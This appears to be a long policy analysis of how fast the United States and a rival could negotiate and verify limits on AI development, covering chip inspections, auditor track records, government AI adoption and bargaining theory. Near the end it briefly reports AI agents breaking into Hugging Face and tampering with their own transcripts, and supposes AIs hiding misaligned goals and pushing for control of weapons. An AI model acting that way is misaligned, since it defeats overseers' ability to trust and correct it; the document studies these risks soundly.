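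The nuclear test-ban treaty shows how long it can take to put verification in place. Governments set up the treaty's preparatory commission in November 1996, two months after the treaty opened for signature. The commission has built around 300 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities, and its network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. But the treaty is still not in force, so the commission has never had the right to carry out on-site inspections. Remote monitoring could start early because each country could agree on its own to host a station.

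Two rivals can set up verification faster. The United States created an agency for the INF Treaty's inspections in January 1988, five weeks after Reagan and Gorbachev signed it. Inspections began that July, one month after the treaty entered into force, and American teams visited more than 100 Soviet sites in 60 days. About thirty Americans also moved in beside a missile factory at Votkinsk to check what left it. The X-ray machine they needed to see inside the missile canisters was not working until 1990, well over a year after they arrived.

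Pay would complicate the staffing of AI inspections. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior engineers on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection rules would need constant revision, since AI capabilities change on a cycle of six to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore favour continuous monitoring, with visits to investigate anomalies. They also want automatic triggers for special inspections, because governments rarely use their right to demand one when the suspected country has a powerful ally.

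### What A and B could do in twelve months

The records above allow a rough design for a verification regime that has to work within a year of signing. The design assumes that both governments apply the agreement as soon as they sign it, before it enters into force, and that each inspects the other directly. The timings are illustrative.

| Months after signing | What A and B do |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Declare every site with computing power above 10,000 H100s and every large owner of chips; promise not to obstruct each other's satellites |
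| 1–3 | Recruit and train inspectors; open whistleblower channels; begin interviews |
| 3–6 | Visit every declared site, count its chips, install cameras, and switch off and seal any chips above the cap |
| 6–9 | Limit the data that groups of chips can exchange; install power meters |
| 9–12 | Add taps on outside links at a few sites; begin surprise visits |

Most of the verification could be put in place soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive and not continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established, so video could replace some repeat visits. The same paper proposes using checks on exported chips as practice for treaty verification.

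Staffing would be a bigger problem than technology in the first months. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of power, many of which hold few AI chips. If A and B have 400 relevant sites between them and a team of ten needs a week at each, finishing in 13 weeks would take 31 teams, or about 310 people. That is roughly three times the inspection staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Most inspectors would count chips and check seals, so A and B could recruit technicians instead of competing for AI researchers.

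The limit on data exchange comes from Scher and Thiergart. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly among themselves but can send very little to the rest of the data centre. That's enough to answer customers' questions but far too little to join thousands of other chips in training one large model. Inspectors could enforce the limit with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing the lab's code, though they would need to make sure nobody added a cable later.

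The regime would be best at confirming that chips are off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require countries to gather their chips into declared sites, where inspectors would monitor them or confirm that they have no power. According to the paper, intelligence agencies probably already know where most large sites are. Keeping chips off is crude and expensive, but inspectors don't have to work out what the chips were computing. It could also slow the takeoff considerably. In the growth formula used earlier, with λ at 1, keeping half of a lab's chips off halves the pace of its research, so every later doubling takes twice as long. A and B could therefore sign a crude limit that they can check this year and replace it with a more precise one when better tools arrive.

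### What that regime would miss

A lab could still do forbidden work on the chips that remain on. Cameras show that a chip is running but not what it is running. The limit on data exchange blocks large training runs, but a software intelligence explosion would consist largely of AIs reading results, writing code and running small experiments. From outside, a thousand AIs doing this research look much like a thousand AIs helping customers with their code. Nobody yet knows whether small experiments are enough to find better algorithms. If they are, most of the feedback loop would go undetected. Catching it would take the taps, shared data centre and auditor that a twelve-month regime doesn't have.

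Verification could also miss data centres that a country hides. Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s because it needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. One automatic classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one, but nobody was hiding the sites in those tests. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government did try to hide sites, inspectors could not rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

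Records of chip sales help only partly with verification. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit is very loose, because 100,000 chips would be enough for a serious violation.

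A government could also rent computing power in a country that hasn't signed, or move a forbidden project into a military site that the agreement exempts. The United States and China could prevent the first only by persuading other countries that host large data centres to join, or by restricting the chips those countries can buy. The second would remain possible until both sides trusted a way to inspect secret work without exposing it. Harack and colleagues treat this trade-off between inspection and secrecy as the central political problem.

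A partial regime can still help despite these gaps, because a violator has to avoid detection every month. If the chance of exposure is 10% each month, it is about 72% over a year. Whether that deters B depends on how much a year of secret progress is worth, and in a fast takeoff it could be worth more than any penalty A can threaten.

Fast progress also lowers the number of chips needed for a violation. On the central values from Chan and colleagues, software becomes ten times more efficient about eleven months after AI takes over all of a lab's research. If forbidden work gains as much as permitted work, a project that once needed 100,000 chips would then need 10,000, about the size at which satellites begin to miss sites. Inspectors who spent the year setting up inspections for 10,000-chip sites would finish just as smaller sites started to matter. By month 17 the same project would need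 about 200 chips, which would fit in two shipping containers.

Tracking every new chip from the factory would be more reliable than searching for buildings, because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and their most important parts. It would still miss chips that are already hidden. Baker and colleagues accept that no regime can block a given capability forever as computing becomes cheaper. They would use verification to monitor the newest systems while people prepare defences against their capabilities.

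## How long institutions take to trust and adopt AI tools

Once engineers have built an auditor that works, A and B still have to connect it to their secret records and act on its reports. Governments are slow to adopt even ordinary software. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Officials said that ChatGPT would soon follow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT arrived on 31 August 2026. By then the public had been using it for almost four years.

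### From a working tool to one a government relies on

Much of the delay came from security. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of testing before the Pentagon approved ChatGPT, and only for unclassified work. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September 2026 officials had yet to bring such models to the secret and top-secret networks. A treaty auditor would read the labs' most valuable secrets, so A would probably want it to pass the tests for classified work, which ChatGPT has not yet passed.

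Government agencies also need money and a contract before they can adopt an AI tool. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), US agencies start preparing their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Disagreements over contract terms can also stop a purchase. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon dropped its plan to offer Anthropic's Claude, declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and told staff to remove its products. About six months later, a federal judge ruled that the designation was illegal.

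A tool also has no authority until a law or contract gives it some. French law, for example, allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator in domestic cases. Forethought is unsure how serious this obstacle is. Courts might already enforce a contract that sends disputes to an AI adjudicator, but companies may not rely on such a contract until a court has tested one. A and B would have to write the auditor's powers into their agreement. If the auditor reports that B has cheated, A may want the right to resume its research that day, while B may want a panel of people to review the report first.

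Officials then have to learn to use the tool well. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes a survey of US public employees about to take an AI course. About half had never used generative AI, and 19% of the non-users did not know whether their employer allowed it. The US State Department has trained about 55,000 people in two years, but Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* warns that familiarity does not necessarily bring confidence. Staff still need to know when to question the tool's answers. If the tool is an auditor, a wrong judgement could end a treaty or let a violation pass.

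A and B must each complete these steps, so they can't start using the auditor until the slower one finishes. If A needs nine months to approve it and B needs twenty, they can start after twenty months. If instead each has a 60% chance of finishing within a year, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that both finish within the year is only 36%.

Neither side would readily accept an auditing tool that the other had built, because it could contain a hidden flaw that favours its makers. The Pentagon treated even an American supplier as a security risk, and Chinese officials have more reason to distrust one. The two sides could build the tool together, but both countries' security agencies would then have to examine every part of it, and do so again after each important change.

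Some of the work of adopting an AI tool can overlap. The U.S. State Department wrote its AI policies while it was building its chatbot, according to the *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026). The lawyers for A and B could likewise draft the auditor's powers while engineers test its security. Building a record of reliable work is harder to speed up, because the auditor has to do the work first.

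### Why a track record takes time

Suppose the auditor has handled n independent cases without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, since any higher rate would make a perfect record even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

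| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Time at ten cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3 months |
| 100 | 3% | 10 months |
| 300 | 1% | 30 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 years |

A and B need about 300 cases without a failure to show that the auditor fails less than 1% of the time. At ten cases a month, that takes two and a half years, which is longer than any of the windows calculated earlier for an accelerating takeoff.

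Even a good auditor may need longer. One with a true failure rate of one in a thousand has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the first 300 cases. After one failure, A and B would need about 474 cases in total to bring the upper bound on its failure rate back to 1%, which takes almost four years.

The calculation also assumes that every case tests the ability in question. A and B mainly want to know how often the auditor misses cheating, which audits of honest labs can't measure. If one audit in ten involved a real violation, they would need 3,000 audits to collect 300 violations. Asking experts to forge records and checking whether the auditor notices would be much faster, but it would measure performance only against forgeries those experts could think of. The cases must also be independent. Auditing the same lab every week adds little, since a trick that fools the auditor once will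 probably fool it every time.

AI companies release new models every few months, and one model's record is weaker evidence about the next. The new model may make fewer mistakes overall and still fail in cases that the old one handled well. Suppose the developer replaces the auditor's model every four months, so that each model handles 40 cases. If A and B ignore the earlier models, the bound never falls below 7.5%. If they instead halve the weight of past cases at each replacement, the total approaches the equivalent of 80 cases, and the bound never falls below about 3.75%. Even with this weighting, they would need about 38 cases a month for the bound to reach 1% just before each replacement.

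They could keep the old model until it had handled its 300 cases, but by then it would face forgeries made by far newer systems.

Politics can also force a change of model. The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, ran on Claude until the president ordered agencies to cancel their Anthropic contracts. Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* reports that the department switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which moved the chatbot's training cutoff back from June 2025 to May 2024. Diplomats who had learned when to trust StateChat had to relearn this with the new model.

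Developers can recover part of the track record by testing tools on past cases. Forethought suggests testing document-checking tools on scandals whose internal files are now public, such as the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. A new model could work through 300 cases in a day, and A and B could repeat the test after every update.

Old cases are easier than new ones, though. The model may have read about Enron during training and already know who was guilty. The files contain only what investigators collected, while a treaty auditor would have to notice what was missing and ask for it. Nobody at Enron was trying to fool an AI, and any fraud the investigators missed would count as honest business in the test. Replays are therefore useful for detecting when an update has broken something, but they are much weaker evidence that the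 auditor can catch a government that has studied how it works.

Forethought also proposes running an AI arbitrator alongside the ordinary process, with people making the real decision and comparing it with the AI's afterwards. This gives evidence from real disputes at little risk, but only as fast as new disputes arise. When the two decisions differ, the human arbitrator will sometimes be the one who was wrong.

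### How quickly governments have taken up AI

Vaintrob argued in *The AI Adoption Gap* (April 2025) that the US government was falling behind the private sector in adopting AI. Private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. The causes she listed included a shortage of technical staff, convoluted purchasing rules, old computer systems and small rewards for officials who try something new.

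Public employees have since nearly caught up with private employees in ordinary use of AI. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports a Gallup survey from the last quarter of 2025 in which 43% of US public employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, compared with 41% of private employees. Frequent use was slightly higher among private employees, at 25% compared with 21%. These comparisons make government adoption look stronger because more private employees work in shops and factories, where people use AI least. Only 37% of public employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% in the private sector.

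Institutions can adopt AI tools very quickly once an approved tool is available. About 80,000 Pentagon staff used generative AI when the second Trump administration began. By September 2026, nine months after the launch of GenAI.mil, 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used it, and about half a million used it almost every day. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a higher figure from the same week, so officials probably count users in different ways.

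StateChat spread quickly too. The State Department introduced it in 2024, and by June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users and was used at 98% of American diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*. The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* reports that it saves each user about two hours a week. The fund paid $18.2 million for the project, so it has an interest in reporting success.

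Diplomats use StateChat mainly for research and drafting. They can check and correct a draft cable (a formal report from an embassy) before sending it. B's officials could not check the auditor's conclusions this way, because it is meant to read A's records without showing them to B. Two million people using a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of how soon a government would rely on a machine's conclusions about a rival.

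Brookings' figures come closer to measuring reliance. US civilian agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, up from 710 in 2023, though clearer reporting rules explain some of the increase. Nearly 60% of those with a known status were still pilots or had not started. Agencies must document how they manage the risks of "high-impact" uses, where AI is the main basis for a decision. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of this documentation. Brookings adds that a pilot may be obsolete before an agency can expand it. At ten times the reference pace, even the Pentagon's wait of almost nine months for ChatGPT would equal more than seven years of AI progress.

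Public bodies that audit government spending do the work most like a treaty auditor's. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit* summarizes an OECD study of 15 such bodies. Of these, 87% regularly used at least one AI tool, but most were at an early stage, and many of the tools were limited in scale. These auditors have legal access to the records they check and seldom face an opponent with the resources of a state.

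### Trials in diplomacy, mediation and arbitration

Forethought expects diplomats to adopt AI tools more slowly than businesses, partly because governments face less pressure to adopt tools that save money. People must trust that an AI arbitrator is impartial before they let it make binding decisions on important matters. Because building that trust and gaining legal recognition may take a long time, Forethought wants work on arbitration to start early. Confidential monitoring is not yet reliable or secure enough, and may also require a large upfront investment.

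The best-known trial of AI mediation is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in October 2024. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted statements the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. In one comparison, 56% preferred the machine's statement to one written by a participant chosen at random to act as mediator. The groups were also less divided afterwards.

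This is good evidence that a model can find common ground in written opinions, but weaker evidence about A and B. The participants had no secrets and lost nothing by agreeing, so they had little reason to mislead the model. Their human mediators were amateurs, and a professional diplomat would be harder to outperform. A government can also accept a statement of common ground without giving up anything.

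Diplomats have mostly tried using AI to prepare for negotiations. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes sessions in which an AI interviewed climate negotiators, suggested questions and combined their answers. Afterwards, 91% said they had gained insights they would otherwise have missed, and coordination time fell by 60%, according to feedback from the sessions. These figures reflect the participants' own impressions, and negotiators who feel better prepared may still wait as long as before for the other side to move.

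Officials in several countries are experimenting with related tools. The German foreign ministry uses AI to process documents and support negotiations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (2026). The American radio station WBGO reported in 2025 that Britain was working on AI for planning negotiation scenarios and that researchers were testing whether AI could monitor ceasefires. A model described in Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) searches for areas of agreement that might lead to a ceasefire. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* predicts that AI will remain a tool in diplomats' hands in the short term.

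Professional mediators are cautious about going further with AI. *AI and the Future of Mediation* (Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds) summarises a workshop of more than 45 mediators and technology experts, whose main concerns included trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. The paper recommends starting with a narrow pilot of a tool that simulates scenarios, and leaving political judgement to people. CMI (2026), a Finnish peacemaking organisation, has promised to use AI only where it demonstrably helps human-led peacemaking.

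In July 2025, the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT) in Spain found that all the major language models were giving dangerous advice about conflicts, which gave mediators another reason for caution. Newer models may do better, and somebody should repeat the test. But better models would not settle the worry about confidentiality, because a warring party also has to trust whoever runs the computer.

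Arbitration has moved a little closer to letting AI make real decisions. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which administers private disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews each decision. Under these restrictions, the AI does not have to judge witnesses and a person remains legally responsible for the result, which avoids two of the hardest problems. A dispute over whether B had secretly trained a forbidden model would raise both problems.

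### Adoption in an emergency

Institutions can move much faster when they have to. In March 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic forced large numbers of Pentagon staff to work from home. On 27 March the department opened a temporary online workspace built on Microsoft Teams, a commercial program for calls and messages. In mid-April Dana Deasy, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, told reporters that the department had activated more than 900,000 accounts.

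Microsoft had already been selling Teams for three years, its cloud service could take on the extra users, and the department was already planning to move to Microsoft's online office software. Officials also limited the workspace to information of low sensitivity and closed it in June 2021, after they had a more secure replacement. They moved quickly partly by accepting less protection for a while, since a leak from an ordinary staff meeting would rarely be a disaster.

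Similarly, State Department teams have built crisis-management tools for life-threatening situations on the platform the department developed for StateChat. That platform drew on a data expertise centre founded in 2019, official strategies for data and AI, and twelve six-month projects on other problems. A department that began this work during a crisis would be years behind.

Vaintrob worries that governments may neglect AI and then adopt it in a hurry. They would then have less time for testing, less bargaining power with suppliers, and more capable and dangerous systems to install. She suggests preparing standby teams of experts, as well as tools that agencies could deploy quickly.

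A and B would find it harder to adopt an auditor quickly than the Pentagon found it to adopt Teams in 2020. The Pentagon could order its own staff to use Teams, but neither A nor B can order the other to trust an auditor. Mistakes would also be harder to notice. People know at once when a video call fails, but an auditor that missed a violation by B would report that all was well, and A might not learn of the mistake until B was too far ahead to catch.

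## Adding up the time, and how much AI could save

Recognising the danger, negotiating, inspecting and building trust each take months or years, but A and B can do some of these steps at the same time. The total time therefore depends on the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. A delay outside that chain adds to the total only if it is long enough to hold up the chain.

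### Which steps have to wait

Officials must recognise a danger before they will open talks about it. Inspectors can't do their full job until negotiators settle which data centres count, what the limit is and who has the right to enter. The auditor can't build up a record on real cases until both sides let it read real files.

Other work can overlap. While diplomats negotiate, engineers can build network taps and let experts attack them, and both countries' security agencies can examine the auditor's code. If A and B apply the agreement from the day they sign it, inspectors can start visiting sites while legislatures debate approval. Early engineering may also shorten the talks because, as Scher and Thiergart note, effective verification has helped bring about past agreements.

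Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the *AI 2040* scenario, describes three steps for the physical work. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all the existing ones, and then move everything into data centres that both can audit. The first step should be quick, because nearly all the companies that design or make advanced chips answer to one government or the other. The third depends on the second, because a chip has to be found before it can be moved.

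A and B could also shorten the path by leaving some terms until later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests an agreement in two stages, because it is very hard to specify how prepared the world should be before restrictions on AI end. Restrictions would be in force during the first stage, which would end once the parties had written that specification. The ozone treaties put the binding cuts second, but the paper reverses the order because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. Restrictions could then start before this long negotiation was finished. Some of the time saved might be lost, though, because a government may fight harder over limits when nobody has said what would end them.

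Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team behind *AI 2040*, wants even more overlap. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares the deal he has in mind to the Second World War alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact and settle details as they arose, instead of relying on one big treaty. The alliance is a useful model for working quickly, but it makes the deal look easier than it would be, because the wartime allies were fighting a common enemy and neither had to check that the other was holding back from something profitable.

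### Three schedules

The table combines the earlier estimates into a fast, a middle and a slow case. All the numbers are illustrative and in months.

| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the danger | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Opening talks | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Agreeing terms | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| Approval at home | overlaps | overlaps | 12 |
| Inspecting and installing | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| Testing and trusting the auditor | left until later | 12 | 30 |
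| **Total** | **18** | **54** | **138** |

In the fast case, an accident alarms both governments in the same month. They agree on terms about as quickly as the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol did, then count chips and seal the surplus within six months. They don't use the auditor at first, so they get a crude cap on running chips.

The middle case optimistically allows 24 months for diplomacy, from alarm to signature. That is the bottom of Guest's 90% range and half his central estimate. A and B then spend a year setting up inspections and another year trying out the auditor. At ten cases a month, the auditor would handle 120 cases in its trial year. Even if it made no mistakes, we could conclude only that its failure rate is below about 2.5%.

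The slow case uses Guest's central estimate of four years. The governments wait for approval before letting anyone in, then install the more complete verification equipment, and then run the auditor through 300 cases. This takes eleven and a half years. If approval, installation and the auditor's trial ran at the same time, it would take eight.

### How much AI could save

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, observed in 1967 that adding processors to a machine speeds up only the part of a job that the processors can share. The same reasoning applies to treaties. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, the new total is

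1 − f + f/s

of the original. Suppose AI makes half of the middle case ten times faster, so f is 0.5 and s is 10. The half that AI can't speed up still takes 27 months. The other half takes 2.7, and the total is about 30. However fast the AI becomes, the total never drops below 27.

| Fraction f | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 47 months | 42 months | 41 months | 40.5 months |
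| 0.5 | 40.5 months | 30 months | 27 months | 27 months |
| 0.82 | 32 months | 14 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| 0.9 | 30 months | 10 months | 6 months | 5 months |

To fit the middle case into a 14-month window, AI would have to speed up about 82% of the work tenfold (f = 0.82, s = 10). If AI can speed up only half the work (f = 0.5), going from a tenfold speed-up to an infinite one saves 2.7 months. Keeping the speed-up at tenfold and raising f to 0.6 saves almost five months.

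A faster takeoff mostly raises s. Going from s = 10 to s = 100 would save A and B about two and a half months in the middle case. But the 14-month window from a two-year lead shrinks to 1.4 months if it opens when progress is ten times as fast.

### Which steps AI can speed up

To estimate f, A and B have to break each step into parts. These splits of the middle case are guesses, but they show which parts take the most time.

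| Step | Months now | Months AI can speed up | Total at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the danger | 6 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Opening talks | 6 | 1 | 5.1 |
| Agreeing terms | 18 | 11 | 8.1 |
| Inspecting and installing | 12 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Testing and trusting the auditor | 12 | 7 | 5.7 |
| **Total** | **54** | **27** | **29.7** |

AI can save the most time on analysis, drafting and the search for deals. Delegates can compare thousands of packages overnight, and lawyers don't need a week to see how a change in one clause affects the others. Forethought also describes "charter tech", software that would read a draft treaty, forecast how the parties would behave under it, look for ways to abuse it and propose safer wording. That could replace weeks of review, although a government that kept such a tool to itself could use it to find loopholes and leave them in.

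AI can help only partly with manufacture and installation. It can plan the inspectors' routes, read camera footage and check chip counts against sales records, but people still have to make the devices, drive to 400 sites and attach the seals. More money would be of limited help, because Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial hardware would cost only a few billion dollars, with perhaps 0.1–1% added to the cost of each new data centre. Forethought imagines robot inspectors one day, which would let AI do more of this work.

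Domestic politics, ratification and judging the other side's intentions will speed up least. A senator can get a good summary of a treaty in a minute and still want to see how voters and colleagues react. Kokotajlo expects social change to be held back by people who think at "1x speed" while AIs think a hundred times faster. He reasonably adds that people with AI assistants would land somewhere in between, so the table assigns AI at least a month of the work of opening talks. Chan and colleagues mention a more speculative possibility, that brain-computer interfaces could let people think and coordinate much faster, but A and B can hardly count on that when planning their schedule.

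Getting to know a rival has been slow so far. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing has held an unofficial dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. They have met 14 times and published three reports on terminology. An AI could draft a glossary in an afternoon, but it could not so easily give the participants seven years of experience of how the other side argues and which promises it keeps.

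Speeding up one step can also leave a slower step holding up the process. In the middle case, approval at home and installation overlap and each take about 12 months, so approval adds nothing to the total. Once AI cuts installation to 7.5 months, approval is the slower of the two. If neither side lets the auditor read its secrets before its legislature approves the agreement, AI saves 4.5 fewer months, and the total is about 34 months instead of 30.

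### Could superhuman negotiators do it in days?

The table assumes that people keep doing the parts they do now. *freeing thucydides*, a self-described speculative online essay, makes the best case that they won't have to. Its title refers to the "Thucydides trap", in which a declining power attacks a rising one while it still can. The essay starts from a standard puzzle in international relations, which is why wars happen even though they are costly and there is almost always a settlement that both sides would prefer. The two sides fail to reach that settlement because each hides what it knows and neither can guarantee that it will keep its word later.

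According to the essay, sufficiently capable AIs could solve both problems. They could exchange secrets safely, inspect each other's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and jointly train a successor to enforce the deal. Leaders wouldn't need to follow the details. By then AIs would be running much of the army and the economy, and the AIs that leaders already relied on would explain why the deal was better than the alternative. Small agreements would then grow into comprehensive ones, possibly very quickly by human standards.

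If, in the middle case, AI negotiators reduced the time for both the bargaining and the auditor's trial to zero, that would remove 30 of the 54 months. If AI also sped up the other steps as in the table, about 16 months would remain, even if approval kept up. That is much less than 30 months and only two months longer than the 14-month window, so the argument is worth taking seriously.

Its weak point is whether leaders would trust the AI. The essay has a good partial answer. A's leader needs to trust only A's own system, which can check B's. But leaders would come to trust a system through long use, and the system able to strike such a bargain would be the newest one. Kokotajlo points out that a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so ordinary testing might not reveal them. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI have become harder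 to oversee, and that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

The essay's deal would also put AIs in control of weapons. A misaligned AI would have a strong reason to recommend that, so A's leader would need to trust the AIs most when they were hardest to check. The essay argues that this trust need not be absolute, because a leader who expects to be hopelessly outgunned within months may reasonably accept some risk. Accepting that risk could speed up the decision but wouldn't make it safer.

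People would still have to choose among the possible deals. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, lists what the United States and China would have to settle, including who keeps the technological lead, who sets the capability thresholds and who inspects sites linked to the military. Sharing algorithms and giving Chinese firms time to catch up would attract Beijing, but he thinks Washington is least likely to accept these concessions. An AI could set out every bargain that leaves both sides better off, or show within a day that none exists, but it couldn't tell an American president how much of the lead to give away. Even in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the president phones Xi Jinping to bargain and threaten, and regulators work out the details afterwards.

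Some of the AIs' own work would also take calendar time. Jointly training a successor could take three months if it resembled today's largest training runs. The essay concedes that building the deals, verifying them and earning trust could all be slow, and that one side might win outright in the meantime. It also suggests that AIs of roughly human ability might be enough if they were trustworthy. This matters because AI negotiators that arrive only when progress is ten times as fast would have at most two months.

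### Digital defences and physical ones

Chan and colleagues make a related distinction between digital and physical defences. In largely digital fields such as hacking, threats and protections could both move at the speed of AI, so defenders might keep up, though human procedures can slow them down. Protection that depends on physical work, such as vaccination, falls behind. The order of advances could make this worse, for instance if models that can help design a virus arrive before good safeguards against misuse.

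A and B's agreement has parts of both sorts. If B uses a better AI to forge its research logs, A can use a better AI to upgrade the auditor, provided both sides approve updates quickly. If B hides chips in a warehouse, A needs satellites, informants and on-site inspectors. Building inspections are therefore likely to fall behind first, even though A and B could set them up soonest.

The distinction also affects how much A and B need an agreement. A could protect itself against a hacking threat by patching its own systems, without waiting for B. But patching won't stop a rival from continuing to accelerate its AI research, so limits on that research require the whole slow process of reaching an agreement.

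### The schedules against the windows

The next table assumes that the clock starts when the window opens, and that AI makes half the work ten times faster in every case. The last column uses an accelerating takeoff with a two-year lead.

| Case | Without AI | With AI | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 18 months | 9.9 months | Yes if the window opens at m = 1 (14 months); no at m = 2 (7 months) |
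| Middle | 54 months | 29.7 months | No |
| Slow | 138 months | 75.9 months | No |

The fast case fits into 14 months as long as AI can speed up at least a quarter of the work, so this result doesn't depend much on the exact value of f. Fitting it into seven months would require AI to speed up about two-thirds of the work, which is hard to believe when so much of what remains is politics and site visits.

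In an accelerating takeoff, a longer lead isn't enough for the middle case, because with the central numbers no lead gives more than 20 months. A longer lead would help if progress were steady. A and B would then need a lead of about five years at twice the reference pace, which is METR's central estimate for Anthropic, or two and a half years at the reference pace. So whether AI research accelerates itself (whether r is above 1) matters more to the middle case than any improvement in the negotiating tools.

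The delay between a dangerous capability and irreversible harm could also change the conclusion. The middle case fits if that delay adds about 16 months to a 14-month window, which is conceivable only for a danger that requires a lot of physical work.

The largest change comes from what A and B finish beforehand. If they have signed and approved the agreement by the time the tools are good enough, only inspection and the auditor's trial remain in the middle case. With AI's help these take about 13 months, which just fits into the 14 months available.

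The fast case fits in the same window with about four months to spare. It assumes that both leaders want a deal from the start, and if either hesitates for five months, it no longer fits.

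## How a fast takeoff changes the willingness to make a deal

The speed of the takeoff affects whether A and B want an agreement, as well as how much time they have to reach one. The schedules so far assume that both want an agreement and lack only the time. If A, the United States, is a few months ahead when progress accelerates, B has to think about what A will do once A is much stronger, and A has to think about what B might do before then.

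One cause of war in *Freeing Thucydides* is that neither side can guarantee it will keep its word later. The political scientist James Fearon explains this *commitment problem* in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides would prefer some deal to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break the deal, and nobody can stop that side from doing so.

A side that is about to become much stronger has a severe commitment problem, because it can promise to be generous later but will then be able to demand more. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now. Fearon points out that this can happen even if the rival doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept. In 1914 German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would soon push harder in the Balkans, and no Russian promise could have reassured them. Fearon thinks this made Berlin more willing to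 risk war, though it probably didn't cause the war by itself.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that a large and rapid shift in power is the underlying cause of several kinds of bargaining failure. A software intelligence explosion could produce such a shift.

### A worked example

Suppose A and B must divide something worth 1 in each of two years. A's chance of winning a conflict is p this year and p + Δ next year. A conflict reduces A's payoff by c1 and B's by c2, once, and whoever wins a conflict this year takes everything in both years.

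If they fight this year, B can expect 2(1 − p) − c2. If they don't, the most that A can give B this year is everything, which is worth 1. Next year A could expect p + Δ − c1 from fighting, so it won't settle for less, and B can get at most 1 − (p + Δ − c1). B does better by fighting this year if

2(1 − p) − c2 > 2 − (p + Δ − c1)

which simplifies to

Δ > p + c1 + c2

With p at 0.2 and costs of 0.1 each, the limit on the jump in A's chance of winning is 0.4. If the jump is 0.5, B expects 1.5 from fighting now and at most 1.4 from peace (1 this year and 0.4 next year), so B fights even if A offers everything it has today. If the jump is only 0.3, peace could give B up to 1.6, and they can make a deal.

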